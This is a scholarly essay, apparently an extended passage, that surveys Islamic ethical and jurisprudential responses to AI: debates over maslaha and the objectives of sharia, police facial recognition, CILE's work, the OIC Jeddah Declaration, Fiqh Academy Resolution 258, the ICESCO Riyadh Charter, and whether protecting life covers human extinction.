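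Raquib and her colleagues stop comparing AI with humans when they turn to software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They would prohibit courts from using it in sentencing, under the principle of blocking the means, because a wrong sentence could ruin a life. But judges also pass wrong sentences, and they do not ask whether judges or the software would make more errors. So although they reject a purely consequentialist test, they reach most of their verdicts by considering consequences. They defend this by saying that they measure consequences against five fixed goods instead of people's preferences. This changes what counts as a good result, but a jurist still has to predict the results and compare them.

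### Benefit, read in two ways

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), Ezieddin Elmahjub, a law scholar at Qatar University, starts from maslaha, which he defines as an ethical state of affairs in harmony with the divine will. He finds two interpretations of it in the tradition. Under the welfare interpretation, benefit depends on how well people's lives go, and more of it is better. Under the duty interpretation, some acts are right or wrong regardless of the total benefit they produce. Islamic jurisprudence therefore allows one scholar to argue for building AI infrastructure to maximize utility, and another to deny that such calculations can settle the question.

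The difference matters when a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash, a case Elmahjub and Junaid Qadir discuss in *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms* (2023). Suppose the car can save five passengers by swerving into one pedestrian. A jurist who reads benefit as welfare would probably want it to swerve. One who puts duties first could object to programming a car to kill someone who was in no danger.

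Even the welfare reading differs somewhat from utilitarianism. *Utility and Maṣlaḥa*, a thesis at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, points out that jurists find a ruling more acceptable the closer it comes to maslaha (benefit), much as utilitarians prefer what produces more utility. But al-Ghazali's definition of benefit excludes some of what a utilitarian would count, such as the enjoyment people get from drinking alcohol.

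Elmahjub wants this plurality to inform global standards for AI, which he thinks Western ethics has dominated. Leaving room for both readings may be sensible for a body that writes standards for many countries, but a regulator deciding whether to license a system needs a way to choose between them.

Raquib responded in *Commentary on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), and Elmahjub's reply, *Navigating the Intersections of AI and Islamic Ethics*, identifies four points in dispute: how to interpret maslaha, understand AI across disciplines, represent standard Islamic values, and apply jurisprudence to technologies. The dispute over maslaha matters most for deciding cases. If reading maslaha as welfare is legitimate, Raquib's objections to calculating utility set one Islamic position against another, and she cannot dismiss the calculation as a Western habit.

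### Adding the objectives to a secular grid

*Exploring Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence Research for Islamic Ethical Guidelines* (Nawi, Khamis and colleagues, 2023) takes its structure from AI4People, a European framework that the philosopher Luciano Floridi and others published in 2018. AI4People pairs four opportunities with four risks. AI can help people develop their abilities or devalue their skills, and it can extend what they can do or remove their responsibility for it. It can increase what societies can achieve or reduce human control, and it can bring people together or erode their self-determination. A society can also lose out by using AI too little, perhaps out of fear.

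Nawi and colleagues sort examples from published studies into this grid without assessing them against the five goods, then recommend the objectives as the "parameter" for future Islamic guidelines. As a result, at least one example ends up in an odd category. They discuss China's use of facial recognition on the Uyghurs under reduced human control, although Chinese officials firmly control the system. They would have described the problem better by asking which goods the Uyghurs are losing.

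Their most distinctive argument is that Muslims should take part in AI research because improving human life is a communal duty for them. If that is right, a community that ignores useful technology neglects a duty. They also say that the order of the five objectives may change with needs and circumstances, but they don't explain who may change it or on what evidence.

### Forming the people who use AI

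*Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology* (Abdelnour 2025) focuses more on users than on machines. Abdelnour, who works at al-Azhar and at a center for Muslim-Christian studies in Oxford, thinks Muslim writers have concentrated too much on whether AI rivals the human mind. The Qur'an speaks of people who "have hearts with which they do not understand" (7:179), and Islamic theology treats the heart (*qalb*) as the seat of moral judgment as well as feeling. He therefore wants Muslims to cultivate the heart as well as protect the intellect.

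In practice, this means asking how AI affects the people who rely on it. Someone who has a chatbot write everything saves time but may lose the ability to write, reason and even think of questions. Abdelnour considers this a spiritual loss too, since the Qur'an repeatedly calls on people to reflect. He accepts that regulation is necessary but thinks reform has to begin with individuals, citing the verse that God does not change a people's condition until they change what is in themselves (13:11). He leaves how to reform the heart to further research.

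This approach addresses adults' overreliance on harmless products, which the others mostly miss. A law can hardly prevent that, though it can stop a company from selling a dangerous product. But self-discipline doesn't protect people who are affected by AI they never chose to use, such as an applicant whom a bank's software turns down.

Abdelnour also disagrees with Raquib about caution, saying that an Islamic view should give AI's benefits "equal, if not greater" attention compared with its risks. Raquib and Qadir helped convene a conference in Lahore in December 2021 whose participants agreed that, in new domains, preventing harm comes before gaining potential benefits. Both sides start from the objectives and care about character, but they would give a regulator opposite advice in a close case.

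### Matching issues to objectives

Many papers from 2024 to 2026 match each of the five objectives to an AI issue. Bias, privacy and accountability appear in most of them. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Maqāṣid Al-Sharīa's Perspective* is typical. It connects the protection of intellect with combating misinformation, and the protection of property with financial technology that complies with Islamic law. It recommends inclusive algorithms, regulation based on sharia, and cooperation between scholars, developers and regulators. Its evidence is a literature review.

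Kannike and Fahm (2025), in *Exploring the Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Ethical Perspective*, use conceptual analysis. Din and Aslam (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics in the Light of Islamic Jurisprudence*, cover accountability, fairness, privacy and dignity, and argue that secular frameworks often overlook the moral demands of faith. Many do, but a demand of faith changes a verdict only if it differs from what secular principles already require.

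Papers of this kind also cite one another as evidence. *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that studies of the objectives show AI can be beneficial if people use it in line with sharia values such as justice and the common good. Al-Ghazali defined a benefit as whatever serves the purposes of the law, so this claim is close to a tautology and no experiment could refute it.

Matching risks to the objectives is still useful as a checklist. A developer who has thought only about privacy may notice that an app also affects marriages or household debts. But the matching doesn't help with trade-offs. Suppose a filter for false medical claims removes ninety percent of them, along with five percent of the true ones. Its designers could make it stricter and lose more true claims, or more lenient and let more false ones through. Writing "misinformation" next to "intellect" doesn't help them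 choose, because both errors damage what people know.

Wong-A-Foe provides rare evidence of how Muslims reason about AI in practice. She spent fourteen months between 2022 and 2024 doing fieldwork in Bandung, Yogyakarta, Jakarta and West Sumatra, observing and interviewing scholars, computer scientists, officials, students and others. Two devout computer science lecturers kept religion out of their teaching of AI ethics, and one said that a harmful system is harmful whether or not the judgment comes from religion. A psychology student thought technological progress served maslaha but considered her faith private. An engineering student at an Islamic university, by contrast, built Qur'anic ethics into her projects.

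Wong-A-Foe concludes that Islamic concepts often lead to similar outcomes to secular principles, but on different moral grounds. Her evidence is a set of illustrative scenes, so it can't show how common this is, but it does suggest that justifying a decision on Islamic grounds won't always change it.

### The charge that the objectives can justify anything

Critics have long found reasoning from the objectives too flexible, and they can cite the variety of these AI frameworks as further evidence.

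1. Almost every AI system helps to protect at least one of the five goods and endangers at least one.
2. For most systems, no text of the Qur'an or Sunna settles which effect matters more.
3. Jurists have no agreed measure for comparing the effects, and no common authority can impose one.
4. A jurist can therefore approve or forbid almost any system without breaking a rule of the method.
5. So the verdict really comes from somewhere else, such as the jurist's own values or the wishes of a ruler.

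The premise about mixed effects is plausible because the five goods are broad. A translation app, for example, spreads both knowledge and lies. As for the texts, *Normative account of Islamic bioethics in end-of-life care* similarly says that in medicine they are the first point of reference where they give a specific instruction, but have limited reach when new problems emerge.

According to *Rethinking Maqāṣid al-Sharīʿa* (2026), even al-Raysuni, one of the theory's leading advocates, acknowledges that jurists have no consensus on objective criteria for a genuine benefit or on who may decide. He thinks few jurists would dispute the categories in theory, and that disagreements start when they apply them. In practice, he says, a majority decision shaped by particular interests often settles the question.

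Al-Raysuni complains that other jurists neglect the universal principles, yet the same study finds that his own fatwas rarely use his system of objectives and rely mostly on a general notion of maslaha (benefit). This finding is awkward for him but less damaging than it looks, because the study selected fatwas that illustrate his general tendency and so doesn't measure how often he departs from it. Also, if al-Ghazali was right to define benefit by the five goods, an argument from benefit may rest on the objectives without mentioning them.

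Critics can cite actual politics to support the claim about rulers. Helmy (2021), in *From Islamic Modernism to Theorizing Authoritarianism*, examines Abdallah bin Bayyah, a Mauritanian jurist who has led the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates. She connects his reasoning with the Emirates' policies against democracy in the region. *A scientometric study of Maqasid al-shariah research* summarizes two broader complaints. Al-Marzuqi accuses jurists of using the objectives to legitimize political power, and Belhaj finds their decisions arbitrary, without a rigorous method or a transparent authority.

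But to prove from a case of abuse that the method permits every conclusion, a critic also has to show that the jurist broke none of its rules. Helmy argues that bin Bayyah's interpretation of maslaha and his doctrine of absolute obedience to the ruler do not rest on the traditional interpretation of the texts. If bin Bayyah had to depart from the tradition to reach his conclusions, then the tradition places some limits on what a jurist can conclude.

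### The classical limits, and better replies

Most classical jurists limited when a ruling could be based on benefit. The Syrian scholar Muhammad Sa'id Ramadan al-Buti (d. 2013) summarized these limits in five conditions. A benefit must fall within the objectives, must not contradict the Qur'an, the Sunna or a valid analogy, and must not sacrifice an equal or greater benefit. Najm al-Din al-Tufi (d. 1316), a well-known dissenter, let benefit prevail over a scriptural text in matters other than worship, but few jurists followed him.

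These limits rule out some things, such as the AI system that sells usurious loans, so the objectives cannot justify everything. The limits help less where nothing is clearly prohibited. The textual limits work only where a text applies, and a jurist cannot tell whether one benefit defeats a greater one without a way to compare them, which the critic says is missing.

Al-Raysuni's reply to the critics has the same weakness. He makes the texts the main criterion of benefit and accuses secular reformers of putting their own idea of advantage above the texts. But he also endorses the saying that "the Sharia is a maṣlaḥa [benefit] and the maṣlaḥa is Sharia", and takes its second half to mean that a clearly predominant benefit may reflect what the law intends. *Rethinking Maqāṣid al-Sharīʿa* objects that he never gives an example of how a scholar is to recognize such a benefit.

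Defenders can also point out that secular principles are no more precise. A bank that wants its software to be fair must still decide whether it should approve the same share of applicants from every group or make the same share of mistakes about each. This is a reasonable reply, but Raquib and her colleagues recommend the Islamic approach partly because it has clearly defined principles and a strong consensus about what a good life is. If the objectives are as open to interpretation as secular principles, they lose that advantage.

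Some scholars use the objectives to reach definite verdicts. *Justification for requiring disclosure of diagnoses and prognoses to dying patients* uses them to argue that Saudi doctors should have to tell dying patients the truth. It also acknowledges that scholars have given contradictory answers to some bioethical questions. One scholar's definite verdict does not show that another would reach the same one. A fairer test would give twenty jurists the same AI case, have half of them use a framework, and check whether that half's answers are closer together than the other half's. None of these papers includes a test like this.

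The best defense is the more modest one that a jurist who uses the method properly has to say which good is at stake, what rank it has, and what the facts are, so others can check each step. Readers can see, for example, that AbuTaleb and colleagues' verdict on AI fatwas depends heavily on treating access to guidance as a refinement. The method may still leave two or three defensible answers, so critics who call it elastic are right about many hard cases, but wrong if they mean that no answer is worse than any other.

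### Police facial recognition

Suppose a city's police want cameras that compare every passing face with a watchlist of violent suspects and missing children. The cameras scan 100,000 people a day, ten of whom are on the list. The system recognizes nine of the ten but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, so the police get about 109 alerts a day, of which 100 are false. Officers check each alert before they stop anyone, which catches most of the errors but not all.

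Raquib and her colleagues discuss a similar case, predictive policing. They say that a system meant to protect life must also be judged by the lives it harms, for instance if it leads police to arrest, jail or injure more people of color. Their reasoning about sentencing software would forbid the cameras, because a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest or worse. Their reasoning about diagnosis might allow the cameras if officers who search with photographs make more mistakes for each person they find than the cameras do. If nobody knows which method makes more mistakes, the priority of preventing harm makes a ban more likely.

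A jurist following Elmahjub's welfare reading would weigh the nine people found against the false alerts and the unease of living under cameras. The obvious starting point for the duty reading is the Qur'an's command not to spy (49:12). If scanning everybody's face is spying, finding more suspects does not excuse it. But the jurist al-Mawardi (d. 1058) allowed an official to spy when a reliable informant reported that a murder was about to happen. By analogy, police might be allowed to use the cameras for a few hours to look for an abducted child.

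Abdelnour lists privacy violations and algorithmic bias among the harms that blocking the means should prevent, but also wants Muslims to pursue AI's public benefits. His evidence of bias includes Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial systems did worse on darker-skinned and female faces. That 2018 study tested software that guessed people's gender, so the police would need to test their own system. His approach also raises the concern that officers may stop using their own judgment once a machine identifies suspects for them. It does little for the passers-by, who do not use the system.

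A secular comparison is the five principles that Anna Jobin and colleagues found most often in 84 sets of AI guidelines in 2019: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Police who followed them would announce the cameras, compare error rates between groups, and name someone who answers for mistakes. But the principles do not settle whether finding nine people justifies scanning 100,000. The European Union settled that question through its AI Act, which generally bans live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions that include imminent threats to life and searches for missing people.

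| Standard | Permanent scanning of everyone | A brief search for an abducted child | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raquib and colleagues | Probably forbidden | Allowed if officers would otherwise make more mistakes | Harm to life |
| Elmahjub, welfare reading | Depends on the totals | Probably allowed | Overall benefit |
| Elmahjub, duty reading | Forbidden if it is spying | Allowed in an emergency | The ban on spying |
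| Abdelnour | Open | Probably allowed | Public benefit and the effect on officers |
| Five secular principles | Open | Probably allowed | Privacy, fairness and avoiding harm |

The verdicts overlap a good deal, as Wong-A-Foe's findings would suggest. The duty reading, with al-Mawardi's exception, comes very close to the European rule, but it rests mostly on a text and a precedent rather than on the five objectives.

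Secular principles and the objectives can lead to different verdicts when a government uses the same cameras to enforce religious rules. In 2023 Iran's police announced that they would use cameras to identify women who went without headscarves in public. The secular principles of privacy and fairness count against this. A jurist who puts the protection of religion first could defend it by arguing that open defiance of a religious rule weakens religion. The ban on spying may not apply, since the women are in plain view. Wong-A-Foe warns that Islamic ethics can, in some contexts, justify exclusion or hierarchy "under the guise of moral protection", and this looks like such a case.

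An opponent of the cameras can also argue from the objectives. Al-Shatibi classed covering the body in worship as a refinement, and if covering it in the street has the same rank, it cannot justify arrests that endanger women's lives. A defender may answer that many small acts of defiance add up to a threat to a necessity, following al-Juwayni's reasoning about trade. The opponent could then cite the verse that there is no compulsion in religion (2:256). Jurists disagree about whether that verse covers Muslims' own observance or only conversion to Islam, and the five objectives alone do not settle which reading is right.

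## What Qatar's research center and the official Muslim bodies have said

Academics publish rival readings of the objectives, but a government that wants an Islamic position on AI needs a text it can cite. Since 2024, bodies linked to the Organization of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), which has 57 member states, have produced several such texts. One of these bodies, a council of jurists, produced its text at a meeting in Doha. Doha is also home to the Research Center for Islamic Legislation and Ethics (CILE) at Hamad Bin Khalifa University, which exists partly to put the theory of the objectives into practice. CILE is probably the institution most likely to apply the five objectives to the gravest dangers of AI.

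### CILE's work on AI

CILE opened in January 2012. Its university, HBKU, says one of the center's methods is to take the science of the objectives "from theory to practice in all spheres of life". The center wants scholars of the texts to work with specialists in the natural and human sciences, and to look beyond short-term crises. Its approach would therefore suit the study of dangers that might take decades to arrive. AI is not among the center's twelve listed fields, which include food and psychology, but in May 2021 it held a two-day internal seminar on the foundations, uses and governance of AI. CILE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes the seminar as part of long-term plans to study AI and Islamic ethics together.

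Mohammed Ghaly, who heads the center, came to AI from medical ethics. His CILE profile, *Mohammed Ghaly*, lists books on disability and the human genome. In *What Makes Work “Good” in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Ghaly (2023) argues that the Islamic tradition contains no insurmountable barrier to using AI at work, provided that employers take precautions. He starts from three traditional ideas: work is good for people in itself, a profession must be one that Islam permits, and workers should maintain good relations with everyone their work involves. The first has the largest implications for AI. If it is right, people would lose something valuable in a society that automated every job, even if everyone received a generous income.

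In an April 2023 lecture, *Islamic Ethical Discourse on AI*, Ghaly discussed three problems for Muslim ethicists. Some people want machines to lead prayers or give fatwas, and in 2019 Dubai announced an AI-powered fatwa service called "Virtual Ifta". Engineers who build humanoid robots have asked scholars whether this is permissible, which raises the doctrine of ensoulment, the breathing of the soul into a human being. Gulf governments have tried to combine international principles, such as fairness and explainability, with respect for local religion and culture.

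The fullest record of the center's thinking comes from a virtual winter school it ran in September 2024 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. According to CILE (2024), Ghaly described fatwas that compare the study of robotics to making idols, because robots resemble what God creates. He contrasted these with the practical machines that Muslim engineers once built, such as al-Jazari's device for ritual washing. Samer Rashwani, who teaches Islamic ethics at the university, warned against delegating moral decisions to AI and would restrict it to collecting data and checking facts. His colleague Mutaz Alkhatib accepted AI as an aid to muftis but not as a replacement for them, a position similar to one the Yaqeen Institute later published.

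CILE also designed a larger conference that the university held in Doha in September 2025. HBKU's *AI Ethics* lists six tracks: healthcare, urban design, security, education, finance and the workplace. Plenary sessions covered armed conflict, the relationship between humans and machines, and dialogue between religious and secular ethics.

Very little of this work applies the five objectives. Ghaly organizes his paper around the ethics of work, and his lecture around ritual, the soul and Gulf policy. Intellect was central to his winter school talk, where he asked whether machines that imitate the mind threaten the human faculty (*'aql*) that makes a person accountable to God. A jurist who wants to protect the intellect has to ask instead what using the machine does to a person's mind. The two questions can have different answers, because a chatbot with no intellect could still weaken the intellects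 of its users.

Explicit use of the objectives is easier to find elsewhere in Qatar. Elmahjub's work on benefit comes from Qatar University, and CILE's university lists *Applications of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Economics Perspective* (2026), a chapter that considers how the objectives relate to AI in Islamic finance.

None of the CILE work described here addresses human extinction or AI systems that escape human control. The closest was a winter school session by Kanta Dihal, a Cambridge associate, on how old stories such as that of the Golem expressed fears about creating something and then failing to control it. Rashwani's limits on AI would reduce its independence, but he proposes them so that humans remain morally responsible. The conference's plenary on war dealt with power, accountability and human dignity. This omission does not show that CILE's scholars think the risk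 is small, since they have mostly answered questions already raised by believers and professionals, who rarely ask muftis about extinction.

### A warning from the OIC's human rights commission

In July 2024, the OIC's Independent Permanent Human Rights Commission issued the *Jeddah Declaration on the Guiding Principles of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, the official text that comes closest to warning about loss of control. The commissioners express concern that AI "could elude and transgress human leadership, effective regulation, and legal accountability". They also refer to "profound risks to society and humanity", a phrase that appears in a March 2023 open letter in which researchers and executives called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

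These phrases are ambiguous, because an AI system could elude human leadership either by resisting its operators or because its owners move faster than the law. The commissioners' remedies mostly suit the second problem. They want independent bodies to audit AI systems, companies to assess their products' effects on human rights, and victims to be able to obtain redress. An auditor can fine a company that breaks the rules, but a fine would do little to stop a system that has already copied itself beyond the company's reach.

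The declaration is more direct about the loss of life. The commissioners discuss autonomous weapons and the military use of AI, and fear violations of the right to life "on an unimaginable scale". They also ask governments to stop using AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights. That request would cover a system that might kill everyone, since people must be alive to enjoy their rights, but the commissioners do not draw this conclusion. Their argument begins with the free will and intelligence that God gave human beings as his deputies on earth, but it rests mainly on international human rights law. They do not use the five objectives.

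The commission left Islamic law to the specialists and urged the OIC's council of jurists to study AI.

### Permissible by default

That council, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, took up AI ten months later, at a session in Doha from May 4 to 8, 2025. More than 230 scholars and experts from over sixty countries attended. In the opening speeches, printed in its *Academy News Issue N56* (2025), the academy's president, Saleh bin Humaid, named the objectives among the sources for the session's work, along with the Qur'an and the Sunna. This gave reason to expect an argument from the objectives.

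In its one-page *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the International Islamic Fiqh Academy says that AI has many benefits and some potential harms. It declares that developing and using AI is permissible by default, subject to six conditions.

1. The purpose, use, funding and results of the system must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
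4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten the security of individuals, society or the nation.
6. People must use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

The jurists never name the five objectives here, but some of the conditions match them fairly well. The ban on insults protects religion, the condition on security protects life, and honesty helps protect the intellect. Nothing corresponds clearly to lineage, though the academy dealt with child welfare separately at the same session. Ashaari, Subri and colleagues (2026), in *Kerangka Fiqh Bagi Kecerdasan Buatan Dalam Islam*, reviewed 33 papers presented at the session and similarly found that the discussion was mostly about legal categories and that the objectives guided it only implicitly.

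The default comes from an old maxim that things are permissible until there is evidence against them. Jurists often treat the maxim as a form of *istishab*, the presumption that a state of affairs continues until something shows that it has changed. *Istishab* was also on the agenda in Doha. Under this default, a company does not need a fatwa before it trains a model, and anyone who wants to forbid the model has to point to a text that prohibits it or a condition that it breaks.

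But the academy does not settle who must prove that the conditions hold. Suppose a company builds a model that may be able to help someone design a biological weapon, and nobody has tested whether it can. If an objector has to show that the model threatens security, the company may release it, because that evidence does not exist. If the company has to show that the model is safe, it must run the tests first. Governments place this burden on manufacturers when they license medicines. The choice matters a great deal for the worst risks from AI, because the systems that might cause them are new and there is no record of past disasters.

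The word "default" suggests that an objector bears the burden of proof. But the conditions suggest that the company does, since they require the system to bring benefit and its users to document what they do, and usually only the company can show either. Perhaps the fairest reading is that the company has to test the system and publish the results, and an objector then has to show from those results, or from other evidence, that the system breaks a condition. How likely a harm must be before it overrides the permission is a separate question about evidence in Islamic law.

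Some classical jurists applied the default more narrowly. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi (d. 1210) held that beneficial things are permissible by default and harmful things forbidden. On his view, a jurist must decide whether AI is beneficial or harmful before applying the default to it. The academy describes AI as having numerous benefits and potential harms, which puts it in both groups. A jurist could instead apply the default to one system at a time, so that software for reading X-rays would be presumed permissible and software for designing pathogens would not.

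Whatever the burden of proof, an AI system known to endanger all human life would break the condition on security. The resolution therefore forbids such a system by implication, although it mentions neither extinction nor loss of control. It also doesn't settle the hardest practical cases. The instruction to "bring benefit and prevent harm" is clear only for a system that does no harm, and the Yaqeen authors think most AI systems bring both benefit and harm.

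The academy also recommended more symposiums and a study of whether Islamic law could grant AI legal personality, the status that lets a company own property, make contracts and be a party to a lawsuit. It asked for the study even though most of the scholars who wrote for the session reject the idea, according to Ashaari and colleagues. These scholars argue that an AI system lacks *ahliyya*, the legal capacity that rests on reason, intention and free will.

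The majority's argument has a gap, since a company also lacks reason and intention, yet most modern jurists accept that it can own property and owe debts. A better objection to making AI systems liable for damage is that a developer might release a dangerous system with few assets and leave the victims to sue it. Developers who expect to pay for the harm themselves have a stronger reason to prevent it. Requiring insurance could reduce the problem, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of humanity.

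### The Riyadh Charter

The jurists in Doha also had a charter on AI ethics written by the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), whose remit resembles UNESCO's. ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, chaired the committee that drafted the academy's decisions on AI. According to ICESCO (2025), senior scholars at the session wanted the academy to include the charter in its final recommendations and send it to all 57 member states. The academy listed the charter among the documents it had reviewed, but not among its recommendations.

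ICESCO's executive council ordered the charter in December 2022. After workshops in Muscat and Rabat, ICESCO (2024) launched it in Riyadh in September 2024 with the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA). Two months before the academy met, fifty-three states unanimously approved the charter in Tunisia, as reported in Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). An American academic journal republished it as the *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026).

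ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), which describes the charter to education ministers, argues that a new charter was needed because existing ones claim to be universal but ignore local cultures. It also says that they are too abstract, since they try to cover every sector, and that they treat public and private uses of AI alike. ICESCO wanted a "local universal", a set of principles that begins from the Islamic world but that other people could accept.

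The drafters also list the secular documents that inspired them, including the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers and others agreed on in California in 2017, the Montreal Declaration of 2018, and texts from the OECD and UNESCO. Most of ICESCO's principles closely resemble ones in these documents.

| Subject | ICESCO's 2024 account | Closest match in the secular texts |
|---|---|---|
| Caution | Precautionary prudence | Prudence (Montreal) |
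| Concern for others | Well-being and solidarity | Well-being and solidarity (Montreal) |
| Human authority | Human control over AI systems | Human control (Asilomar), human oversight (UNESCO) |
| Responsibility for harm | Accountability, redress and compensation | Accountability (OECD) |
| Truth | Truth and authenticity | No principle of that name |
| Extinction | Not mentioned | Planning for existential risks (Asilomar) |

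The resemblance weakens the complaint that secular charters fail to reflect Islamic values, because the drafters would have needed to change more if those charters had failed badly. ICESCO adds a list of virtues for people who build and use AI, including wisdom and reliability, as Raquib and her colleagues also recommend. It often refers to Islamic values and the role of the family, but its account does not mention the five objectives.

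More surprisingly, ICESCO's account has nothing on existential risk, even though it puts the Asilomar principles at the top of its list of models and keeps the idea of human control. The Asilomar principles call for people to plan for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, and to place strict controls on systems that can improve themselves. ICESCO most likely left this out because its mandate is education, science and culture, and the drafters criticize other organizations for going beyond their expertise.

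The same mandate makes the charter more relevant to epistemic harm. It addresses when it is ethical to use AI to produce, transmit and share knowledge. The charter calls the principle of truth and authenticity a cornerstone. Under this principle, AI should be transparent about how it works, contribute to human knowledge and safeguard the integrity of intellectual work. A chatbot that disclosed its methods but filled a library with plausible but false texts would still violate the principle.

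This principle seems to have lost prominence since then. ICESCO and SDAIA signed an agreement to implement the charter on December 15, 2025, and ICESCO (2025) named seven principles behind it. They require AI to be fair and humane, protect privacy, work safely and reliably, and benefit society and the environment. They also require the people responsible for a system to act with integrity, explain how it works and answer for what it does. The list includes neither truth nor precaution. The seven principles closely resemble those in SDAIA's guidelines for Saudi Arabia, and a secular regulator could adopt them all unchanged.

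Diplomacy probably explains part of this, since 53 governments with different laws and schools of jurisprudence can agree on fairness more easily than on what protects religion. Domestic politics can have the same effect. At CILE's winter school, Siti Liyana Azman said that constitutional barriers and competition from secular frameworks keep Malaysia's government from making much use of Islamic ethics for AI, although most Malaysians are Muslim.

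### The fear of depending on other people's AI

The charter's sponsors followed it with an AI index, which they launched in Baku. An SDAIA spokesman quoted by Leaders MENA said the index would turn the charter's principles into indicators of how ready countries are for AI and how far they have adopted it. A country can presumably do badly on such an index by adopting AI too slowly. This reflects a worry, found in nearly all the official texts, that Muslim societies will end up depending on technology that others own.

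ICESCO's AlMalik warned that by 2030 the Islamic world would receive only 2 percent of the global benefits of AI. Muslims make up almost a quarter of humanity, so that would be less than a tenth of a proportional share. The figure is shaky, because elsewhere in its account of the charter ICESCO uses the same 2 percent for the Islamic world's contribution to the global AI market, and concedes there that the projection rests on technology from several years earlier. Two percent of the market ICESCO forecasts for 2030 would be about $36 billion.

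The wording about benefits closely follows a 2018 estimate by the consulting firm PwC, which put the Middle East's share of the gains at 2 percent, or some $320 billion. If ICESCO took its figure from there, it leaves out Indonesia, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria, where a large part of the world's Muslims live. The concern doesn't depend on the exact number, and the human rights commission raised it without one in the Jeddah Declaration. The commission said that AI's benefits go mainly to a few states and companies and might remain with "a club of the rich". It wanted wealthy countries to transfer AI technology on favorable terms and a global fund to pay for research in poorer ones.

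Ghaly places some of the responsibility on Arabs themselves. CILE's *HBKU’s Wamdha Newsletter Dedicates Special Edition to AI Ethics Conference* (2025) lists his interview with Al Jazeera among the coverage of the Doha conference, under the headline "AI is not to Blame for the Arabs' Technological Weakness".

Dependence also raises religious concerns. Muslim institutions that built their own infrastructure could choose the training texts and decide when to update, which would address AbuTaleb and colleagues' complaints about Western training data and unannounced changes. Qatar already has its own family of language models, Fanar, from CILE's university, but the general-purpose Fanar model did much worse than Google's Gemini in the tests by Gaben and colleagues. On those scores, a school that switched to Fanar for independence would get more wrong answers about Islam.

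Whether independence justifies such a cost depends partly on how highly it ranks. Attia, who made the strength of the Muslim community an objective, would give it more weight than Yusuf, who did not. On either view, the cost would be justified for a hospital system that would stop working if a foreign supplier withdrew its software, because patients would die, but not for a national chatbot built mainly for prestige.

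The fear of dependence can conflict with the fear of catastrophe, since one is a reason to build AI faster and the other a reason to slow down. How much they conflict depends on what a country builds. A country that adapts an existing open model for Arabic speakers and runs it on its own computers gains much independence and adds little to the danger. Trying to overtake the leading laboratories adds another competitor with a motive to skip safety tests. Resolution 258 allows both by default, unless someone can show that trying to overtake the leaders breaks the condition on security.

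Dependence also gives Muslim governments a reason to care about existential risk, though none of these texts develops the argument. A country with no advanced AI industry would suffer in a global catastrophe but has almost no say in how laboratories elsewhere prevent one. The Jeddah commissioners ask for developing countries to have a larger role in governing AI, citing the digital divide and human rights. Their case would apply even more strongly to a danger that no country could escape by choosing not to develop AI.

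### Official statements in 2026

Official bodies addressed AI several times in 2026, mostly to protect the role of the mufti. In November, Turkey's directorate of religious affairs, the Diyanet, hosted fatwa boards from different countries in Istanbul. Their closing declaration stated that people should not regard AI applications as an authority for fatwas, according to Haberler's *Diyanet'in fetva toplantısı sonuç bildirgesinde yapay zeka uyarısı yer aldı* (2026). On December 1, the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk (2026) reported that the secretary-general of Egypt's Supreme Council for Islamic Affairs had said AI tools are neither an approved religious reference nor a standard for legal rulings. In *حكم استخدام تطبيقات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) في الاستفتاء*, Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar al-Ifta, discusses the use of AI applications for fatwas together with the qualifications that a mufti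 needs.

These statements agree with the Yaqeen verdict that AI may not issue fatwas on its own, and they come from offices with more official standing. They are also narrower, because they concern the protection of religion and a use of AI that competes directly with the scholars making the rules. That doesn't make them wrong, and muftis probably understand this use better than any other. But official Islamic thinking about AI is most active on a risk that is modest compared with extinction.

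The broadest recent remark came from Koutoub Moustapha Sano, secretary-general of the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, at a conference in Fez in April. The academy's *Secretary-General Chairs the Session on “Coexistence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) reports that he praised another speaker's conclusion that the real challenge is to safeguard the human intelligence that created AI, and ended by calling for AI to stay in the service of humanity "rather than becoming a force that dictates its course". Taken literally, that call expresses a concern about loss of control. But his examples were of students who sit together and ignore one another because of their devices, and he was giving a closing speech, not issuing a ruling. The academy could be more specific at its 27th session, which Malaysia has offered to host in Kuala Lumpur.

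## Protecting life and lineage: does it cover human extinction?

Official Muslim bodies have warned of AI that escapes human leadership and of weapons that kill huge numbers of people, but they have not connected these warnings to the protection of life as an objective of the law. A jurist who wants to argue that Islamic law requires people to prevent human extinction has to start from rules about much smaller dangers.

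### What the protection of life covers

The Qur'an forbids killing anyone except by right (17:33), an exception that covers lawful punishment and war. A murder victim's family may demand retaliation or accept compensation instead (2:178). Jurists also derived a duty to keep oneself alive. A starving person may eat pork or carrion (2:173), and most jurists held that he must, so someone who refuses it and dies has sinned. They extended this duty to saving others, so a worshipper who sees somebody drowning must break off the prayer and help.

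Each of these rules concerns one person or a few. The verse usually cited for a wider reading is Quran 5:32, which follows the story of one of Adam's sons murdering the other. According to the verse, whoever kills a person, except in retaliation or for corruption in the land, is like someone who has killed all of humanity, and whoever saves a life is like someone who has saved all of humanity. The Federation of Islamic Medical Associations (FIMA, 2026) cites it in an argument about public health policy, which protects whole populations.

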